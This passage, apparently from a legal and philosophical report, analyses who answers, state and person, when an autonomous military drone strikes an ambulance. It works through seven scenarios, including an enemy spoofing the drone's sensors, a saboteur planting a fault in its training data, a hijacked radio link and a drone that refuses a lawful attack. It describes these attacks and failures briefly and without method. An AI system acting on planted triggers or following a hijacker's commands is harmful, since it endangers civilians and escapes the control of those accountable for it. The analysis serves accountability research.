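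In 1898 Spain gave a practical reason for holding states responsible for officials who disobey orders. It argued that letting states disown such officials would in effect permit abuse, because outsiders can seldom prove whether an official acted on orders. The rule does not normally cover private acts, such as a soldier on leave robbing a shop. In war this limit is uncertain. The First Additional Protocol of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes a warring state responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces, and some lawyers take that to include private acts.

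None of these provisions mentions machines. Lawyers can apply them to the drone by treating it either as something like an agent of the state or as a tool, in which case the relevant conduct is that of the soldiers who launched it.

### The argument that the user performs the attack

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, an essay in the Journal of International Criminal Justice, Gaeta (2024) makes the fullest case for treating the weapon as a tool. She considers weapons whose learned behaviour neither programmer nor user can fully predict. She argues that the user still performs the attack, even in an unintended engagement, and that the attack is attributable to the user's state.

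The argument assumes that a machine does not itself act in the legal sense. Some scholars disagree. Gabriel Hallevy defines an act as any physical performance, willed or not, so a robot that moves its arm has acted. Gaeta takes the traditional view that an act expresses a person's will, and argues that software which surprises its makers is still carrying out an algorithm that people wrote. Hallevy's followers can reject that view, but the disagreement matters little here. Even if the machine has acted, so has the person who used it, just as a man acts when he sets his dog on a child.

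Gaeta also separates the act of attacking from the circumstances that make it criminal. The International Criminal Court's definitions list as separate items that the accused directed an attack and that the object of the attack was civilian. If "directed" already meant "aimed at civilians", the second item would be superfluous. The commander therefore performs the act by launching the drone, and a fault that sends it into an ambulance changes only the circumstances. One objection is that the commander directed an attack on armoured vehicles, and that the strike on the ambulance was a different attack, which no person directed. Gaeta answers that a failure of any conventional weapon raises the same problem, and nobody doubts who fired a shell that lands on a hospital. The comparison is weaker for a drone that picks one vehicle out of fifty. But the commander chose to let the drone pick, and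 whether he had the intent that a war crime requires is a separate question.

Attributing the user's conduct to the state relies on attribution being a legal rule that does not depend on a chain of causes. A state can act only through people whose conduct the law treats as its own. The lawyer Berenice Boutin objects that some human conduct must have caused the breach. As Gaeta reports the objection, Boutin thinks the link between launch and breach is too weak when nobody can override the weapon. But Boutin accepts the link when an operator has only a limited chance to abort, because senior officials authorised the system and set its parameters. Gaeta replies that officials also authorise weapons that nobody can override, so the same link should be enough there. This seems right, and the Commission in any case chose not to make causation a requirement for attribution.

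Boutin proposes treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction or control, which article 8 covers. This could free the state of responsibility when the weapon departs from its orders. Gaeta points out that the rule on disobedience applies to organs and official bodies, not to those who merely act under a state's control. The Commission's commentary also excludes from article 8 conduct that has escaped the state's control.

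Gaeta argues that the rules on attacks bind states directly, whatever weapon they use. The law of rescue at sea instead requires states to make ships' masters help people in distress, and a ship without a crew may have no master. She also warns that if unpredictable software prevented a strike from being attributed to the state, governments could answer every accusation by blaming a machine that nobody can explain.

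Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also holds the state responsible, through the commander who decided to use the weapon. She finds this unfair to a commander whose weapon passed its legal review and then failed in conditions like those it was tested in. If armies ever field weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, she suggests, the law could treat them as state agents, making the state responsible without anyone having to blame the commander first. A drone that acted against its instructions would then resemble the officers who shot Caire, and its state would still be responsible. Calling the weapon "rogue" therefore does not help the state under either theory. The unfairness is also smaller than Pacholska suggests, because attribution does not require fault, so a state can owe compensation for a launch that would not justify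 a court martial.

### Whether an honest mistake breaks the law

Even if the strike is attributable to the state, the victims must show a breach, and the state has a better defence on this point. Pacholska imagines a base with an automatic defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach it carrying machetes for protection and do not heed the warnings. The system marks them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander gives the order to fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska considers it defensible to say that this honest and reasonable mistake did not violate the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

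Some authority supports her view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also read intent into the rule. But the treaty text does not mention a state of mind when it forbids making civilians the object of attack. It adds the word "wilfully" only when it defines the corresponding crime. Gaeta holds that an honest mistake does not excuse a breach of this rule.

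The defence fits the drone badly even if Pacholska is right about the law. The sentries looked at the villagers and formed a false belief about them. In the known-error version, nobody formed any belief about the ambulance, and anyone could reasonably have believed only that the drone would seldom make such a mistake. In a second variant of Pacholska's example, the system fires without asking the sentries, and she finds a breach because the army had not done everything feasible to check who was coming. States can object that this reasoning would put them in breach nearly every time an autonomous weapon errs. That burden is heavy, but it consists mostly of paying for damage caused by the state's own weapon.

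Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, goes further, arguing that most "unintended engagements" are indiscriminate attacks, which the law already forbids. On this view, aiming to reduce them to an acceptable level weakens an absolute rule. The warning about the vocabulary is fair, but the claim about the law is too broad. Under the First Additional Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if, for example, it is not directed at a specific military objective or uses a weapon that cannot be so directed. Using a drone that spares 995 of 1,000 ambulances does not obviously fit that description, though launching it over a road that leads to a hospital might.

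### The seven versions

The table separates attribution from the question that lawyers would then argue about.

| Version | Is the conduct attributable to the drone's owner? | What the dispute would be about | Another state that may answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Yes, even if the commander broke the army's rules | Very little | None |
| Known-error | Yes | Precautions against an error the army had measured | None |
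| Learned-shortcut | Yes | Whether review and testing should have found the convoy rule | None |
| Deceived | Yes | Whether the army should have expected and checked for false signals | The deceiver's |
| Planted-fault | Yes | Whether the ministry checked its suppliers properly | The saboteur's |
| Taken-over | Probably not the strike, but its own failures are | Security of the radio link and attempts to stop the drone | The hijacker's |
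| Refusing | Yes, but nothing was hit | Nothing, because the law permits the attack without requiring it | None |

In the learned-shortcut version, blaming the company that trained the software doesn't help the ministry, because the soldiers who launched the drone belong to the state. That holds even though a private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special cases, such as when the law gives the company governmental powers or the state directs the work.

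When the enemy deceives the drone, the owner's soldiers have still launched the attack, just as a soldier who acts on a forged order still fires for his own side. Sending the false signals is a separate act, attributable to the enemy. If the enemy only wanted to protect its port, it may have done nothing unlawful. If it chose the ambulance and made the drone identify it as a tank, it has arguably attacked the ambulance with someone else's weapon. A saboteur's state is likewise responsible for the tampering if its officials did it or gave the instructions, but this does not remove the owner's responsibility.

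### When the hijacker's state answers

Gaeta writes that unintended engagements during an attack are attributable to the state that launched it, "whatever their cause". Taken literally, this would cover the hijacked drone. But Gaeta's reasons support the opposite conclusion. If the person who uses a weapon performs the attack, then the hijacker who steers the drone into the ambulance is its user and performs that attack. The owner launched a separate attack, on armoured vehicles.

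The strike becomes the hijacker's when the hijacker, rather than the owner, determines what the drone attacks. If the hijacker moves the marked area to a road beside a hospital, the strike is the hijacker's, even if the drone's own software then picks the vehicle. Jamming the recall signal does not change whose strike it is, because the drone continues the owner's mission. Some cases fall in between. For example, the enemy might only lower the attack threshold from 0.97 to 0.90, and the drone might then mistake an ambulance in the original area for an armoured vehicle. The owner chose the place and the type of target, and the enemy made the mistake more likely, so it is hard to see why either state should escape responsibility.

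The hijacker's conduct must also be attributable to a state. This is easy to establish if the hijackers are soldiers or intelligence officers. If they are private hackers, article 8 requires that they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts have disagreed about how much control that takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed and equipped, would be American acts only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case, under which the state must help to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as pay for them. The International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was deciding which rules of war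 applied to an individual's trial, and left the degree of control to be judged case by case.

Suppose the enemy's army gives a group of hackers money, transmitters and a general plan to disrupt drones, and the hackers decide on their own to fly one into an ambulance. Under the 1986 test, the strike is probably not the enemy's act, though the enemy may be responsible for supporting the group. Under the looser test, the strike might be the enemy's act if the army also supervised the group. The enemy can change the result afterwards, because article 11 attributes conduct to a state that acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. If a minister announces "our forces destroyed this vehicle", the enemy may become responsible for the strike even if investigators could not have proved that it was. If the hackers have no link to any state, the strike is not the act of any state, and the victims can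 base a claim only on what the drone's owner failed to do.

### What the owner still owes

A state can also commit a wrongful act by omission. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. A review that ignores use by an enemy seems too narrow for a drone that anybody with a cheap transmitter can redirect, though a ministry could argue that the article's reference to the weapon's "employment" permits it. The owner may be unable to direct such a drone reliably at a military objective, and the reviewers must check for that.

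The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Suppose the enemy takes control of the drone three minutes after launch, the unit notices at minute five, and the drone hits the ambulance at minute twelve. In the seven minutes after noticing, the unit may be able to trigger a self-destruct device or warn the hospital. If it does neither, its inaction is the conduct of its own state, even though the strike is the enemy's. If the drone has no self-destruct device, the question is whether the ministry should have required one.

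No article of the Geneva Conventions or their protocols requires states to encrypt drone communications. A duty to secure drones has to follow from broader rules, including the obligation to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them. What that duty involves depends on what is feasible. A state that sent commands over an open channel would find it hard to argue that it had met the duty, but one whose encryption was broken by a new and expensive attack may have done enough.

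### "It went rogue" and "it was hacked"

A state can also admit the act and plead force majeure. Under article 23, the plea requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft across a border. The plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, or if the state had accepted the risk.

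A state that says the learned-shortcut drone "went rogue" has a weak plea of force majeure. Nobody foresaw the convoy rule itself, but the event must also not be of an easily foreseeable kind, and misleading patterns in training data are a familiar fault. The army could also have met its obligation by leaving the drone on the ground. A ministry's best reply is that the Commission still allows the plea when a state contributed to the problem unwittingly and in good faith, through something it might have done differently in hindsight. Thorough testing would support that reply, but it would not make the strike unavoidable. Pacholska distinguishes a mechanical malfunction, which lawyers usually treat as force majeure, from a design failure, which may breach the duty to review weapons. The convoy rule is closer to a design failure because it is in every copy of the system, unlike a fin that snaps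 off one drone in flight. The plea is weaker still for the known-error drone, because the army had the error rate in writing.

"The system was hacked" is a better plea, because the interference comes from outside and the Commission accepts that another state's military operations can produce force majeure. If the enemy was steering the drone, the strike was not the owner's act, so the owner hardly needs an excuse. The plea matters most when the enemy deceived the drone, because the attack is then still the owner's act. The plea's success depends on whether the owner could have foreseen and resisted the deception. The owner would also have to prove the interference, often without the necessary logs.

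The Ukrainian drones that jamming and wind carried into Finland resemble the aircraft in the storm, at least until the jamming became too well known to count as unforeseen. In two precedents from the First World War, German airmen bombed the Swiss town of La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915 and a French airman bombed Porrentruy in 1917. Both incidents were put down to the airmen's negligence, and Germany and France each promised to punish those at fault and pay for the damage.

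Two other articles limit both pleas. Under Article 26, neither can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart. Kgomosotho notes that the International Court of Justice has called the ban on indiscriminate attacks "intransgressible". If that means peremptory, force majeure could not excuse a strike that breached the ban. Article 27 leaves open whether a state owes compensation even when its plea succeeds, so the ambulance crew's families might still have a claim.

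### What the UN talks have settled

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2019 the states endorsed eleven guiding principles. The one on hacking is clear but weak, as it says only that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. Under another, accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2022 the expert group added that a state is responsible for every wrongful act it commits involving these weapons. This confirmed that the ordinary rules apply, but the group did not explain how they apply to a drone under an enemy's control.

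According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a later draft, from November 2024, also included duties for states throughout a weapon's life cycle and an obligation to ensure human responsibility. In March 2026 the draft still ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this but insisted that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

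The final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the parts of the text that states including Russia and the United States weakened. The final version no longer mentions design and development, the stages at which engineers can create a learned shortcut and saboteurs can plant a fault. It also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a weapon did what it did, would help outsiders test a claim that somebody hacked the drone. The report is not binding, so these cuts remove no existing duty, but they leave less for a future treaty to build on. Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", according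 to a UN transcript.

The ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the draft's existing elements and add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature. These limits would make it harder to target a petrol station with a drone, but they would not stop a hijacker.

The review conference of the convention ended early on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that Brazil and six other states had proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The states instead agreed on a two-year mandate that also lets the expert group recommend the instrument's legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews'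 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. The convention works by consensus, so a single party could block a binding protocol in 2028.

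## Which people answer for the strike

A state can pay for the destroyed ambulance without establishing who was to blame. The crew's families may want to know who was, and perhaps to see that person tried. Some philosophers argue that after certain strikes by autonomous weapons, no person is to blame, and they call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With ordinary machines, the manual shows who has control. A woman who burns down her house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because no user could have expected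 that.

Matthias thinks that machines that learn fit neither case. He imagines a Mars vehicle that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, uses the records to choose its route, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, the programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the vehicle relied on experience it had gained on Mars. Nobody had enough control over the decision to deserve blame. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or deal with this gap in responsibility. Two decades later he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

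The drone in the seven versions stopped learning before delivery, so the Mars example doesn't fit it. But Matthias also points out that people can't look up what a neural network has learned and can only infer it from tests. This applies to the learned-shortcut drone, whose makers did not know about the convoy rule.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, turned the idea into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no error. It has worked out that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument about who is responsible has four premises:

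1. Someone must be able to answer for deaths in war. Armies owe even their enemies this minimum of respect, so a weapon is wrong to use if its killings typically leave nobody responsible.
2. The programmers did not choose the act. If they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the users took on that risk. And the more a weapon learns for itself, the less its programmers can predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
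3. The commander could neither foresee nor control the act. An officer who fires artillery answers for a shell that lands off target. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun, because orders influence its choices without determining them.
4. Nobody can punish the machine. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that others could pity. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone.

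Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but understand too little to be blamed. An army that uses these weapons must either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish an officer for something the officer could not control.

### Taking a known risk

The comparison with child soldiers can also support the opposite conclusion. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Kony is responsible for what those children did, even if he had little control over each of them, because he gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them. Someone who hands a learner the keys to a car and walks away is likewise negligent. On this view, a commander who sends out a weapon that is not quite fit to choose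 targets is responsible for its choices.

This reply works well when the commander knew or should have known about the weakness, as with the known-error drone, whose documents give the error rate, or any drone launched in untested conditions. It works less well for the commander who launched the learned-shortcut drone in ordinary weather, relying on test results that the ministry had accepted. That commander took a small, documented risk of hitting ambulances, but did not know that the drone was almost certain to hit any ambulance in a convoy.

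Simpson and Müller offer a further answer for such cases, using the example of a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers keep to the weight limit. If it collapses under an overweight lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineers are. For weapons, the authority regulates design, engineers build to the required reliability, and commanders stay within the stated conditions of use. If the convoy drone is far less reliable at the front than the standard demands, the people to ask are the engineers who chose the pictures and the officials who accepted the tests.

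Blame for the strike is spread over many people. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, treats every person, decision and technology leading to the use of force as a point where accountability can apply or fail. It suggests that a longer chain of them could mean more people to question. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler goes further and argues that any gap in responsibility comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology.

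A weakness of shared responsibility is that each person's share can be tiny. One engineer accepted a convenient batch of pictures, a tester ran out of time, and an official signed a form that forty others had signed before. Each may deserve a reprimand, but no court would imprison any of them for killing an ambulance crew. A US Navy practice that Filler describes is a partial remedy. A captain who was asleep when her ship collided with another can still lose her command, because the navy holds her responsible for building a crew that acts safely without her. An army could likewise make one named officer answer for each type of drone, with dismissal as the penalty. The families would then know who answered for the strike, though that officer would not necessarily be guilty.

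### Signing for the risk in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if that person has no causal link to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person gives up some freedom to an unpredictable machine in exchange for the prestige of the office.

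Consent partly resolves Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because an officer who volunteered to take the blame has little reason to complain about having to resign. But agreeing to this doesn't make someone blameworthy. Even if a general had volunteered, a court that jailed them for a strike nobody could have foreseen would be punishing an innocent person, and the victims' families might see the sentence as just for show.

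*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more demanding version, modelled on the instructions patients can sign for a time when they will no longer be able to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" after working with the weapon in trials and simulations. The simulations would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow each decision. The commander would then sign with real knowledge of the weapon, which is one of the things responsibility requires. This only helps if the rehearsals resemble the war. If they included no convoys, for example, the commander would not learn how the weapon handles them.

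Others question whether punishing a machine is impossible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law could deter AI agents directly, whether or not they are conscious, because an agent that needs money and computing power for its goals has a reason to avoid conduct that would lose it those resources. The paper proposes companies that AI systems run and humans own, which could be sued and lose their assets. This is a serious answer for AI agents that plan ahead, but the drone's recognition software does not plan, so a fine could not deter it. The families would also not learn from a fine why the ambulance crew died, which Sparrow thinks they have a right to know. The paper also proposes a reliable record that ties every act of an AI system to a particular human, which is more useful here.

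### No worse than other weapons

A different reply accepts that some strikes leave nobody guilty but denies that this is special. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who hold this kind of view "deflationists" and describes them as trusting existing institutions to absorb any remaining uncertainty. It contrasts them with "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, for example, points out that a soldier who kills civilians by mistake usually commits no war crime either. He argues that gaps around autonomous weapons would matter only if they were larger than those with human soldiers.

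Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that since the 1980s pilots have fired missiles that switch on a seeker, find a radar and destroy it with no human supervision after launch. He added that the radar might be on the roof of a hospital.

Pacholska locates the gap in the law of war. She argues that an honest and reasonable mistake about civilians breaks no rule. If so, it makes no legal difference whether the wrong information came from a sentry or from software. She connects this to the "Rendulic rule", under which commanders are judged by what they knew at the time. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted him of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed that Soviet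 troops were about to follow him.

A case without autonomous weapons shows the gap she means. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Americans had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The US military found that its forces had violated the law of war and disciplined 16 people, but prosecuted nobody for a war crime because, in its view, nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

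The comparison with human error has limits. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that an existing accountability gap is no reason to accept another, and doubts that anyone can compare the two cleanly. The errors also differ in scale, because a faulty network makes the same mistake in every copy, while a confused soldier makes it once.

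The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it. Heller's comparison bears mainly on the culpability gap. The Kunduz crew could at least tell investigators what they had believed, but the convoy drone can supply only a number. Filler replies that human decisions under fire are opaque too, and that a machine's log may record more than a frightened soldier remembers. That is true of what the drone detected, but less true of why the system classified it as armour.

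Simpson and Müller accept that nobody can be blamed for some deaths, such as those caused when a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge. They allow weapons that cause such deaths if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and if that risk is as low as technology can make it. Drones that hit fewer ambulances than artillery would have hit meet the first condition, but they may fail the second if a higher attack threshold would have spared more ambulances.

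Sparrow has never claimed that every self-guided weapon creates a responsibility gap. In 2007 he thought that existing systems still resembled artillery. Interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because a human had chosen gas tanks as the target, picked the petrol station and launched the drone. He is not very worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from a tank, but finds it easier to see what is wrong with something like Claude choosing targets. He still wants a ban on autonomous weapons and expects armies to hand over more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people act together to stop it.

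By that standard, none of the seven drones falls into his gap, because each carries out a task that people set. The hardest case is the learned-shortcut drone if the engineers varied their pictures, the testers followed the best available methods and the commander kept to the documents. Nobody would then be to blame for the ambulance crew's deaths. This is possible, but an inquiry should conclude it only after ruling out fault by the people involved.

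### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A criminal conviction requires more than moral blame. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against medical vehicles that lawfully display the Red Cross emblem. Under article 30, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They have knowledge of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

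The commander in the ordered version meets all of these requirements. In every other version with a strike, the commander performs the attack by launching the drone but believes it will hit armoured vehicles, so the mental element is missing.

It is difficult to decide whether someone who is almost certain that an error will occur can be said to intend it. An army that launches 500 drones with a 2 per cent error rate can be almost sure that some will hit the wrong target. But if 100 commanders launch five drones each, each commander has only a $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10 per cent, chance of causing a wrong strike. Only the general who authorised all 500 launches can be almost sure that one will occur.

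Even the general has a strong defence. The attacks were aimed at armoured vehicles, and the statute covers expected harm to civilians under a separate crime, which requires knowing that the harm will be *clearly excessive* compared with the military advantage. Lawyers can argue about whether mistaken strikes belong in that comparison. An argument that the general intended to hit ambulances because the error rate was known would be weak, since motorway builders can also estimate how many people will die on the road without intending those deaths.

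Some courts accept recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, as enough for guilt. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully", the First Additional Protocol's word, includes doing so recklessly. The ICC's judges have read article 30 more narrowly, requiring virtual certainty about the consequences. If a commander knew that testers had flown the drone only in summer, launched it in snow over a road full of ambulances and did not care what it hit, the Yugoslav tribunal might have convicted, but the ICC probably would not.

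National law can reach further, since many countries punish negligent killing and armies can discipline soldiers who ignore a weapon's limits. But those proceedings depend on the army or state that launched the drone, which may prefer to drop them. An acquittal doesn't show that the launch was right. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), the political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that the debate concentrates on legal compliance, although lawful conduct may still be unethical.

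### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes they did not order. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, it applies when forces under a commander's effective control committed a crime, the commander knew or should have known about it, and the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it punished. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent. If a drone counted as a subordinate, command responsibility would close much of the responsibility gap, because courts could convict an officer for failing to supervise it.

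Comparing the drone to a subordinate makes some sense, because a commander gives it a task, can recall it, and ought to ground it if it misbehaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also notes that states have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. But the doctrine of command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and a drone cannot have the intent that most war crimes require. Nor can a commander hand it over for trial. An article in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* says it is beyond reasonable debate that machines lack agency and cannot take on legal obligations. Armies do not treat artillery guns as subordinates, and treating the drone as one would imply that someone other than its user had carried out the attack.

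The doctrine still applies to the people around the drone. If a colonel learns that one of his captains has put ambulances on a target list and does nothing, he may be guilty of the captain's crime. He cannot be guilty of the learned-shortcut strike in this way, because no subordinate committed a crime. After the first ambulance is hit, he can say that nobody could have foreseen it, but after three, all in convoys, he has enough information to suspect the pattern. If he then launches a fourth drone without an investigation, he is knowingly taking a risk, and a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt can convict him for his own decision without treating the drone as a subordinate.

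### The developer's bill

War crimes law seldom applies to engineers. Under the Rome Statute, a person who merely assists a crime is liable only if their purpose was to facilitate it, and a company that sells target-recognition software normally has no such purpose. Civil law is the more obvious route, because in many countries the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, often even if the maker was careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* contrasts war with the car industry, where some companies, such as Volvo, intended to accept full liability for accidents with their self-driving cars, which gives them a reason to make the cars safe. "You don't really have liability in war," says the philosopher Peter Asaro, though the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product.

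American law protects suppliers from most other claims. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. His father sued the manufacturer, and in 1988 the Supreme Court used the case to create the government-contractor defence. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

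The maker of the known-error drone meets all three conditions, because it disclosed the error rate and the drone performs as described. The defence is less clear for the maker of the learned-shortcut drone. The ministry specified an error rate but never approved a convoy rule, so the maker alone may have chosen the fatal feature. The defence can also discourage testing, because a supplier needs to warn only of dangers it knows about. A company that never tests its drone on convoys has no known convoy errors to disclose. Contracts can fix this by listing the tests that the supplier must run.

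Enemy civilians face a further obstacle in American courts. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that in combat neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to the people the military attacks, even by mistake. An ambulance crew's relatives would probably lose an American lawsuit for the same reason.

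The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, could strengthen claims against some developers. It would make developers of the most advanced AI models liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. The drone's image-recognition network is probably too simple to count as such a model, but a language model that draws up target lists might. Much would depend on whose intentions count when deciding whether an action was "unintended". A court could read the word to cover an agent that an enemy tricked into adding an ambulance garage to a list, since neither the developer nor the army wanted that. Unless the final text dealt with weapons expressly, suppliers would argue that the contractor defence still protects them.

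### The nearest operator

Because engineers are hard to sue and generals are hard to convict, blame can fall on whoever was operating the system at the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand because of automation, lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public criticism was directed at the pilots.

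Rules that require a human to approve each strike can create crumple zones, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Responsible Statecraft observes that an officer who approves a target proposed by a neural network cannot inspect the reasons for the proposal and so verifies nothing. If an operator supervises 20 drones and each reports a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 30 seconds for each decision. Suppose the screen shows a blurred shape labelled "armoured vehicle". If the operator lets the drone attack and the shape turns out to be an ambulance, the record will show that the operator could have stopped the attack.

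Filler describes a corresponding danger higher up, which he calls "moral car washing", where leaders push accountability downwards by pleading that they lacked knowledge and control. Some operators do deserve blame, such as one who sees a red cross and ignores it. A fair inquiry would ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to stop the attack. If any of these was missing, the inquiry should then examine the people who decided to assign 20 drones to each operator.

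### The seven versions

The table shows what each person might answer for, morally as well as criminally. It assumes that the commander of the taken-over drone could not choose its radio and only the attacker in the last column worked for the enemy.

| Version | Commander | Operator | Developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | War crime | War crime if the operator knew what was on the list | Nothing | None involved |
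| Known-error | Little within the tested conditions, more on a road to a hospital | Nothing, unless there was a real chance to abort | Nothing if the stated error rate was honest | None involved |
| Learned-shortcut | Nothing at first, more once a pattern appears | Nothing | Careless pictures or tests | None involved |
| Deceived | Launching into known interference without safeguards | Ignoring signs of a false position | Leaving out a check that the contract required | War crime if the attacker chose the ambulance |
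| Planted-fault | Nothing | Nothing | Failing to check data and suppliers | War crime if the attacker meant the sign to mark ambulances |
| Taken-over | Failing to act once warned | Failing to report the loss of control | A radio link weaker than promised | War crime if the attacker knew it was an ambulance |
| Refusing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing if disclosed, perhaps breach of contract if hidden | None involved |

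Interference shifts most of the blame to the person who interfered if that person chose the victim. A hijacker who recognises the ambulance and steers the drone into it has the intent and knowledge that prosecutors could not find in the drone's commander. An enemy who sends false signals does not control the weapon directly, but the Rome Statute covers committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one. Someone who makes an ambulance look like a tank so that an unsuspecting unit's drone will destroy it has arguably done this. A technician who jams satellite signals to protect a port has not committed a crime through another person, even if a drone then goes astray and kills an ambulance crew.

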